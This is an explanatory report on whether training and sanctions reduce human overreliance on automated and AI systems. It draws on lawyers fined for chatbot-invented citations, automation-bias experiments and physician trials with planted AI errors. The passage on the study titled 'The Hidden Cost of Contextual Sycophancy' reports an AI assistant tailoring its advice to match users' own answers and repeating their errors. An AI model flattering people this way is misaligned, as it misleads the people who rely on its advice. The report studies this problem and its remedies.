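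Lawsuits may not push other departments to retrain officers. Oliver received $110,000 in a settlement, and the case summary *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (Kamani, 2026) mentions no training among the terms. Woodruff lost in August 2025. The judge found her arrest troubling but ruled that her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and her lawyer planned to appeal (Michigan Public, 2025). The officer had a match and a lineup, whereas Osorio says his arrest rested on a match alone. A police force that reads the two rulings together could conclude that holding a lineup protects its officers from liability, even though a match and a lineup aren't enough under Detroit's current policy.

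### Untrained users at the FBI

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FBI staff had used face search services largely without training. Only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed a course on facial recognition, which the FBI recommended but did not in practice require.

Detroit allows only trained officers to request a search. The same rule at the FBI would have excluded about 95 percent of those users and given the bureau an immediate reason to train them, though it would not have made the other 5 percent good at judging a match.

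## Lawyers ordered to take courses after citing invented cases

Lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases no court decided, and judges have begun ordering some of them to take courses. A lawyer can check a chatbot's citation in minutes by looking up the case, whereas a detective may need weeks to find out whether a face match is right. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) describes orders to take courses as a growing trend among federal judges. These orders fit the definition of a retraining mandate better than Detroit's settlement does, because a judge has first found that a particular person made a particular error.

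### How a chatbot invents a case

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. The legal documents it was trained on contain many citations in a rigid format: two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. When a lawyer asks for a case that supports an argument, the model can fill in each part plausibly even if no such case exists. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects these incidents, gives much the same explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to check it.

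In early 2025, New Jersey lawyer Raja Rajan cited "Behm v. Lockheed Martin Corp., 460 F.3d 860 (7th Cir. 2006)," a nonexistent case he had taken from ChatGPT, according to *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The company, the series of reports and the court named in the citation are all real. His two motions contained five bad citations. Two of the cases didn't exist, one was about a different point of law, and later decisions had reversed or overruled the other two.

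Some AI products for lawyers retrieve real documents and write answers from them, but they make errors too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put these products' rate of invented or false answers at 17 to 33 percent. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer would still have to check the answers.

That duty predates chatbots: under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a motion certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. Judges can punish carelessness without finding bad faith. The official notes to the rule's 1993 amendments already list "seminars or other educational programs" among the possible sanctions, so judges didn't need a new power to order courses. But Rule 11 sanctions are meant to deter, so a judge can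 order a course partly because it is a nuisance, even if the lawyer has nothing to learn from it.

### What the judges ordered

The table shows five orders. The hours count as continuing legal education, the courses lawyers take after they qualify.

| Lawyer and date | Course | Payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raja Rajan, February 2025 | One hour on AI and legal ethics | $2,500 | None |
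| Greta Kemp Martin, December 2025 | A course on AI hallucinations | Over $20,000 | None reported |
| David Stich, February 2026 | Three hours on responsible use of AI | None | Share what he learned with local lawyers |
| Lenden Webb, April 2026 | Two hours on supervision and two on AI | $1,001 | Send the order to his firm's lawyers and paralegals |
| Kelly Guagenty, May 2026 | A course on generative AI in law | None | Prove attendance and create new procedures at her firm |

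Judges don't seem to agree on how much training a lawyer needs. Rajan had to pay $2,500 and take one hour of training, while a Texas appeals court ordered the same payment and eight hours for a brief with four fake citations, according to *Court Orders Continuing Ed, $2,500 Sanction For Texas Attorney's Fake AI Cites* (Mealey's, 2025). UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which a Texas bankruptcy judge ordered six hours of training and nearly $30,000 in fees. Accounts of these orders don't mention a test, so lawyers can apparently comply just by attending the course.

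Stich had less left to learn than most lawyers ordered to take a course. By the time of his first sanction, a $500 penalty in November 2025, he had canceled his subscription to the AI tool, promised never to use AI again and taken courses on its risks, Law360 reported. Three more hours on using AI responsibly were unlikely to change much, since he had stopped using it. Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* (2026) reports that he also had to publish what he learned, for example in an op-ed or blog post. That requirement may have been more useful, because the piece could reach lawyers who hadn't made the mistake yet and writing it would show whether he had understood the course.

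The order against Webb is the only one of the five aimed mainly at a supervisor. Katherine Cervantes, another lawyer at his firm, had submitted a brief with a fake citation. The order sanctioning her, *Hill v. Workday* (2025), found a failure "to check or even try to read the cited law." Magistrate Judge Peter Kang then sanctioned Webb primarily for not overseeing her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026), so half of his required hours were on supervision. Webb and Cervantes had attended several seminars on AI before the order against Webb.

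Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that Guagenty had to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent such errors. Requiring a second person to open every cited case before filing would protect the firm much more than a memo reminding everyone to be careful. The requirement would still apply after she leaves, and it would cover colleagues who never took her course.

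The cause of the invented citations was less certain in Martin's case. The judge strongly suspected that Martin had used AI to produce them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). If the suspicion was wrong, a course on AI hallucinations would have addressed the wrong problem. If Martin never files another fake citation, the reason could easily be the payment of more than $20,000 rather than the course.

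In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk caught fabricated quotes in the first draft of a lawyer's motion, according to The Straits Times. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotes that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer had trusted the tool's answer even though he had just seen it invent quotes, so he probably needed practice in checking more than a lecture about hallucinations.

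### Lawyers who did it again

Rajan's is the best-documented case of a lawyer repeating the error after a judge ordered him to take a course. In 2025 he told the court that ChatGPT was new to him and that he had never imagined it could make up cases. If that was true, he didn't know a basic fact that even an hour-long course could teach.

By March 2026 the lawyer had filed another motion citing at least one invented case. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, Judge Kai Scott (2026) fined him $5,000, ordered him to take further courses on AI and legal ethics, and threatened to refer him to Pennsylvania's disciplinary board if he did it again. She also ordered him to provide proof of the relevant courses he had already taken. Her opinion doesn't establish whether he had completed the first course, so it may have failed to change his behavior, or he may never have taken it.

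In either case, he could no longer claim not to know that chatbots invent cases, having paid $2,500 over two of them. He now said that he had been rushing to meet a deadline and didn't normally practice law. Scott replied that he could have asked for more time, and she saw "inability or unwillingness to rectify his behavior." Inability might call for more training, but unwillingness calls for a stronger deterrent or taking away the opportunity. She ordered more of both the fine and the course, so if Rajan stops citing invented cases now, nobody will know which of them worked. His case is as much evidence against the first fine as against the first course.

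Two judges in related cases each sanctioned Stich for a faulty brief. He had filed both briefs on the same day in June 2025, before either judge sanctioned him, so the second sanction was not for a relapse.

Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who practices alone, repeated the error after being warned, but he had not been ordered to take a course. According to The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026), he filed a motion with numerous false citations in a trademark case, and the judge ordered him to explain them. His explanation appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation, and a later brief contained more. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, concluded that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded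 him. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client without a trial.

Neither account mentions an earlier order to take a course. Feldman's case is therefore evidence about the effect of warnings and threats, and it does not show whether supervised practice in checking citations would have helped him. He had blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms," so he evidently knew about the problem while he was still causing it.

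### Why the number of cases can't settle it

Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had invented. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the records, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

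People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, or about 59 percent. Courses for lawyers can't reach them, so the total would remain high even if those courses worked perfectly.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called lawyers' misuse of AI "a problem that is getting worse – not better," despite news stories and courses. A case list from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces quotes the remark. The trend may since have reversed. The number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026). The database's headline figure is a running total, so it would have kept growing even as new cases declined.

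Neither trend shows whether courses work, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how many people use AI and how often courts catch invented citations. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs one year, one in a thousand contains an invented case, and courts record 30 percent of those, adding 30 entries to the database. The next year lawyers file 200,000, the share with an invented case falls to 0.7 in a thousand, and courts record 60 percent, adding 84 entries. Lawyers have become 30 percent less likely to make the error, but the annual count has nearly tripled. A falling count could be just as misleading if judges had become less likely to write about fake citations.

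These numbers are made up, but real counts do miss invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that courts probably miss many invented citations and don't mention many others in their decisions. Most decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

Comparing lawyers whom judges sent on courses with lawyers they only fined would be more useful, but nobody has published such a comparison, and it could easily mislead. Adam Feldman (2026), who is not the lawyer in the trademark case, reviewed 100 recent US cases in *After the Hallucination* and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error were much less likely to face serious consequences. If judges tend to give remorseful lawyers a course and evasive ones a large fine, the first group may repeat the error less often simply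 because they are more careful.

Some fined lawyers took courses without being ordered to. William Becker Jr., a California lawyer, had attended one and promised to take another before a judge fined him $2,000 without ordering any, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* (2025).

A fair comparison would need records that courts and bars could keep fairly cheaply:

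- each sanctioned lawyer's bar number, so that researchers can find the same person in other courts
- the exact terms of the order
- the date the lawyer finished the course, and any AI courses taken earlier
- every later filing, including those with no errors
- the result of running the same citation check on all of those filings

For example, Charlotin's database entry for *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a Texas case from November 2024, records a $2,000 fine, a mandatory AI course, and a requirement that the lawyer notify his client. But the fields Vaquill lists don't include whether a lawyer finished a course or what they filed afterward.

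Checking every later filing matters because sanctions for a second offense are probably rare. If 5 percent of fined lawyers repeated the error and a course halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 lawyers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The database has only 587 US entries involving lawyers. Even with enough lawyers, judges would have to assign the courses at random, or researchers would have to find another way to make the groups comparable.

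### Training every lawyer

A general training duty could reach lawyers before they first file an invented citation. This is attractive because the problem affects large firms as well as lawyers who work alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologized in April 2026 for a filing that contained AI hallucinations.

In late 2025, the large state bars in New York, California and Texas were focusing on offering AI courses, according to Bloomberg Law. When a course is optional, the lawyers who sign up may be the ones who already worry about errors. The main lesson is often not to rely too heavily on AI, which is true, but police forces gave roughly the same advice to the detectives who made wrongful arrests. A mandatory course would do more if each lawyer had to find the invented case in a sample brief before getting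 credit.

### Fines, certificates and automatic checks

Fines make sense for lawyers who know the risk and skip the check to save time, but the fines may be too small. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that a lawyer values at $300. The median payment recorded for US lawyers in the database is $3,000. A lawyer who considered only money would skip the check unless the chance of such a penalty was above 10 percent. With the largest payment, about $110,000 in an Oregon case, a chance of about 1 in 370 would be enough to make checking worthwhile.

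The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk to a lawyer's license, which may matter more than the fine. It also assumes the lawyer knows there is a risk. Someone who believes ChatGPT can't invent a case will put the risk at zero, and no fine will deter him until he learns otherwise. The argument for courses is strongest for lawyers like him, though a short warning might work just as well.

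Some courts require lawyers to certify in writing that they have checked their citations. Scott's standing order requires anyone who used generative AI for a citation to disclose this and certify that every citation is accurate. Bloomberg Law reports that a bankruptcy court in Oklahoma requires an attestation form for filings that use AI. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to court rules that will require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

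A certificate has one advantage over a course, in that it reminds the lawyer on the day of the filing. However, a lawyer's signature already certifies much the same thing under Rule 11, and a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it could sign the certificate the same way. Scott cited her standing order when she asked Rajan to explain his second set of citations, so the order evidently hadn't stopped him. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all lawyers and declined to adopt it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed two years of certification on one sanctioned firm.

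In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that rules requiring lawyers to label AI-assisted work will produce useless labels, because AI will be in so much office software that lawyers would have to label everything.

Automatic checks are closer to an engineering control. A court's filing system could look up every citation and return any brief containing one it can't find. This would also cover people without lawyers, and it wouldn't depend on anyone remembering a course. Charlotin has a stake in the idea because he has built such a checker, which he offers to demonstrate to interested readers. The court would need a complete database of decisions, or the system would also reject briefs that cite real cases.

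Such a check could have caught four of the five cases Rajan cited in 2025. Two didn't exist, so looking them up would have been enough. Later courts had reversed or overruled two more, which legal databases flag. The fifth was a genuine Supreme Court decision, but somebody had to read it to find that it concerned a different point of law from the one he cited it for.

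## Experiments in training people to catch a system's errors

People who supervise automated systems must compare the output with other evidence to catch some errors, such as a real case cited for the wrong point of law. Psychologists have tested whether training makes people better at this, planting the errors themselves so that they know how many there are. In their experiments, practice with a system that fails helped more than a warning that it could fail, but the benefit seems limited to the kind of failure people practiced on.

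### Practice with a faulty aid

Several of these experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. AutoCAMS is conventional automation, not AI. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within a target range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A diagnostic aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair.

The operator can accept the diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. These readings stay hidden until she clicks them and disappear after ten seconds, so the researchers have a record of everything she looks at. She also has to write down one reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appears, which leaves her less time for checking.

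In an experiment published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, 24 people were trained to use a diagnostic aid. Some experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterward, though still not completely.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21 percent of participants, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few errors to compare, the experiment is better evidence that the training changed how people checked than that it prevented mistakes.

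In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. The students spent the first day learning to diagnose faults by hand. On the second day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

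The students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only warned | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute when all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
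| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The training made a large difference to the first missed fault, even in this small experiment. By the second, the other group had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned about as much from one real failure as the trained group had from the training. The advantage of the training was that people had their first failure during practice, when it could do no harm.

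Learning that the aid could miss a fault did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. These students watched the system more closely between alarms than the others did, but when the aid named a fault, they checked its answer no more carefully. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

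In one way, it is sensible for people to distrust only the kinds of failure they have been shown, since a driver with a faulty fuel gauge has no particular reason to distrust the speedometer. But it means a course has to include every important way a system can fail. A radiologist who practices on a tool's false alarms may get better at doubting the spots it marks without getting better at finding the tumors it misses. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator may have had a similar problem, since those who practiced puzzling instrument readings did no better with unfamiliar ones.

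### The effect of one early failure

An employer can also plant an error after training, on the first day of the job. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested something close to this in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, with 88 engineering students. All of the students had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them to cross-check the diagnostic aid every time. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the working session was wrong. The aid then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many people followed that last diagnosis.

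| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference of 16 percentage points is statistically significant, but with only 11 errors in total, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points.

The early failure also affected people's checking for longer than it affected their stated trust in the aid. Their trust fell sharply, and the researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. But people kept checking almost everything even as their trust recovered. Among those who received 20 correct diagnoses, people who had met a failure looked at 97.4 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Someone who evaluated a course with a trust questionnaire,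 which is a cheap method, could therefore wrongly conclude that the course's effect had worn off.

The experiments were too short to show how long the habit lasts. The longest session took two hours, and skills usually fade over months.

The group without an early failure made far fewer errors than the students in the missed-alarm experiment, 74 percent of whom followed a wrong diagnosis. This may be partly because the test of diagnosing by hand excluded anyone who couldn't work out the right answer alone. If so, employers should make sure operators can do the task themselves before teaching them to supervise a machine that does it.

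Thorough checking didn't always help. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had opened them all. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this looking but not seeing.

People can open all the evidence without understanding it, which is a problem for any mandate that accepts a log or a signature as proof of checking.

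Having an aid do less, so that the operator stays involved, did not prevent automation bias in another experiment by Manzey and colleagues. They gave 56 students either no help or one of three aids, and the bias appeared with all three aids. One only diagnosed the fault, one also listed what to do, and one carried out the whole repair if the operator agreed.

### Telling people to verify

Practice with failures takes a simulator and several hours, while an instruction to check the system's output takes almost no time or equipment. Instructions would therefore be much more convenient if they worked.

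*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research she carried out with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes a test of this with 144 students. They performed a simplified flying task on a computer, alone or in pairs. They had to keep the aircraft on target, watch gauges and press buttons at certain points on a map, while an automated aid announced what needed doing. Everyone knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six directives that the gauges or map contradicted.

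The experimenters gave each person or pair one of three instructions. The table shows how many of the six wrong directives a person or pair followed on average.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and here are the two kinds of error people make with such aids | 2.59 |

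Telling people they must check made no statistically significant difference compared with telling them they could. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen didn't help either. But explaining the two kinds of error, omission and commission, reduced wrong responses by about a third compared with telling people they could check. The order to check may have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't detect, since that group also averaged somewhat fewer wrong responses.

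None of the instructions reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. Skitka doesn't settle why. One possible reason is that a wrong directive gives the operator something to check at a particular moment, but when the aid gives no alert, she has to keep watching the gauges without a prompt. The students who practiced with missed alarms in AutoCAMS did watch more closely, so practice may be able to teach a habit that an explanation can't.

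A second person didn't help in this experiment either. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong directives as people working alone. Many of the remedies in earlier cases depend on a second person, such as Uber's second employee in the car and Detroit's second examiner. However, the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, whereas a second examiner's main task is to examine the match. An employer who adds a reviewer should probably not give that reviewer another job at the same time.

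In a 2010 review of this field, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is right in the sense that training doesn't eliminate it. Even after hearing about both kinds of error, Skitka's students followed 43 percent of the wrong directives, although the correct information was on their screens. But a short explanation reduced errors by a third, which is a worthwhile improvement, and practice with failures reduced them by more in some tests. The review is a good reason to reject an order that consists only of a reminder to verify, but it doesn't show that no training is worth ordering.

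Most of these participants were students who used an unfamiliar simulation for a few hours, with no career, patient or passenger at risk. Professionals might check more carefully because they have more at stake, or less carefully after many uneventful shifts.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Doctors have more expertise than these students, and a chatbot's advice is harder to verify than a gauge reading. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. That is much more than the one to eight hours judges have ordered for lawyers.

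The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. The researchers randomly chose half the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but serious mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

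Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice also made doctors less likely to put the correct diagnosis first (76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent).

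These averages understate the effect of an individual error, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points per flawed case. Some doctors also never saw the errors, since only about 70 percent in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

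The trial therefore gives good evidence that doctors who have taken a fairly long AI course remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It doesn't measure the course's effect, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the course didn't help against such errors, or they might have lost 28, which would mean it halved the loss. A judge or hospital can cite the trial as evidence that AI training isn't sufficient, but not as evidence that it doesn't work.

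The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Doctors given flawed advice did worse than doctors given sound advice, but part of that gap could come from lacking correct help rather than from being misled. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to know how well similar doctors do unaided on the same cases.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection in a reply to the trial. They argued that any wrong information would have a similar effect. On this view, a doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note might do just as badly, and we would learn little from the result about how people treat machines in particular. The trial can't rule this out, but the researchers could have tested it by giving another group the same wrong advice under a senior doctor's name.

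A wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever misled the doctor, but the cause should influence what a course teaches. If doctors defer to ChatGPT because it is a computer or because it writes fluently, they need to learn about language models. If any confident suggestion would mislead them, they may need more practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence, and lessons on prompting would do little to help.

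Long professional experience isn't enough protection either. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
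|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start were, in effect, the opposite of failure training. Many people are probably introduced to a new tool in a similar way, because vendors are likely to demonstrate it on cases it gets right. A useful follow-up experiment would include two obvious errors among the first ten suggestions, to test whether radiologists become as careful as the AutoCAMS students did.

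### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help AI-trained doctors by changing what they saw on the screen. They randomly divided 72 doctors into two groups. Each doctor judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

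One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The second trial can't show how much of the loss from erroneous advice the cues recovered, because it had no group with error-free advice. The gain was about half the 14 points that doctors lost in the first trial, but that trial used an older version of ChatGPT, so the loss in the second may have been different. The confidence interval for the gain also includes effects too small to matter much.

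The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have helped, because a doctor can't use a general accuracy figure to decide which of the six recommendations to doubt. *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interfaces, supports this. People who saw the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong, whereas showing its confidence in each answer helped them rely on it less in those cases.

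This was a design change, even though it worked by influencing the doctors. The light may have looked better than it would in a hospital because the researchers planted errors in the recommendations, which gave other language models a good chance of disagreeing with them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text might make the same one, and the light would be green. Doctors who had come to depend on the light could then be worse off than doctors who had never seen it.

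The trial also doesn't show that the cues can replace training. All 72 doctors had received AI training, which may have helped them use a warning.

### Testing the training itself

To measure the effect of a course like the doctors', researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to this than the Qazi trials do. It tested an AI-literacy intervention on people who ranked items in survival scenarios with advice from an AI assistant. The accuracy of a person's first ranking strongly predicted the accuracy of their final one. Neither their condition nor whether they did the task before or after the intervention made a significant difference.

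A null result from one short intervention doesn't show that AI courses in general are ineffective, but the experiment also found a reason why they may struggle. The assistant tended to adapt its advice to the ranking a person had given it, and the more of the person's mistakes it repeated, the worse its advice was. Someone who had learned to compare the AI's answer with her own judgment would take their agreement as confirmation, even when the assistant had only repeated her error.

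This complicates some common advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before looking at the AI's. This is sensible because people who already have an answer can notice a disagreement. With a chatbot, though, they should not share their answer until the chatbot has given its own. A course could teach this quickly, and a designer could enforce it by having the software collect the clinician's answer without passing it to the model.

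The same review recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, which would bring the failure training from AutoCAMS into hospitals. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), the medical students whose own diagnoses were weakest benefited most from AI, but students did not appear to distinguish reliably between its helpful and harmful influence. The paper suggests similar training that combines teaching about AI's limitations with practice cases and a faculty-led discussion. Both proposals fit the evidence from process control, but neither publication tested the training it proposes.

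Qazi and colleagues' first design could provide such a test with one addition. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to take no course, the 20-hour course, or a few hours of practice with planted errors, then give them all the same mix of sound and flawed recommendations. Doctors assigned to no course could take one after the trial. The practice should include errors both similar to and different from those in the test, because the AutoCAMS results suggest that people may learn only what they practiced.

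### Rejecting correct advice

People who have seen a system fail may also start to reject its good advice. Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls it under-reliance. A course that replaces overreliance with under-reliance could do more harm than good, particularly when the system is usually right.

In Skitka's first study, 80 students did the flying task with or without the automated aid, which failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, compared with 2.44 for students with it. But across all 100 events, students without the aid responded correctly to 83.7 on average, compared with 88.7 for those with it. Training people to ignore the aid completely would have nearly eliminated one type of error but made their overall performance worse.

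The danger may be greater with experts. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that many people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained people, including physicians. This is compatible with the trials in which doctors and radiologists followed wrong advice, because the same person may accept a wrong suggestion that sounds plausible and reject a correct one that doesn't match her first impression.

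A simple measure of how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice is the difference between how often they follow each:

discrimination = (share of correct advice followed) − (share of wrong advice followed)

A person who follows all of the advice or none of it scores 0, while someone who follows all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 percentage points.

Here is how three groups of operators might compare, using invented numbers. The system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

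| Operators | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Discrimination | Good outputs rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 45 | 80 |
| After a course that teaches suspicion | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 225 | 60 |
| After a course that teaches checking | 95% | 40% | 55 points | 45 | 40 |

The course that teaches operators to be suspicious reduces accepted errors by a quarter, but only because they reject more outputs of every kind. They are no better at telling good outputs from bad ones, and they reject nine more good outputs for each additional error they catch. An employer who counted only accepted errors would miss the rejected good outputs. The course could still be worthwhile if an error might kill someone and rejecting an output only means doing the work by hand.

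Real experiments can produce the opposite pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The simplest version gave one overall recommendation, and the most detailed added explanations and separate advice for each kind of input data.

| | Plainest version | Richest version |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
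| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Discrimination | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The overall score improved by five points, but people hardly got better at recognizing errors. They followed the AI more often, which raises the score when most of its advice is correct. A person who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 75 percent, more than the average in any of the four groups.

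Whether the richer version is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With it, people accepted about 7.2 more pieces of correct advice and 2.1 more pieces of wrong advice per 100 decisions than with the plainer version. The plainer version was therefore better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The ratio of harms is probably far higher when the mistake leads to a wrongful arrest or a missed cancer.

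In *Engaging with AI*, questions that prompted users to think about the AI's suggestion made them more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. The questions were part of the interface, so the experiment doesn't show that people would keep asking themselves such questions after a training course.

There is much less evidence on whether training makes people over-correct. Reichenbach and colleagues found that people who had experienced an early failure checked more of the readings behind correct diagnoses but did not take significantly longer to decide, which suggests that they became more careful without losing much time. But the researchers did not report how often people rejected a correct diagnosis. In the missed-alarm experiment, trained students requested about a third more readings per minute when the aid was silent, which could be a burden over an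 eight-hour shift.

The second Qazi trial offers indirect evidence about whether its on-screen cues led doctors to reject good advice. Each doctor's score covered the three sound recommendations as well as the three flawed ones, so rejecting sound recommendations would have lowered it. Any such loss must have been smaller than the gain on the flawed cases. Separate results for sound and flawed cases would show whether there was a loss.

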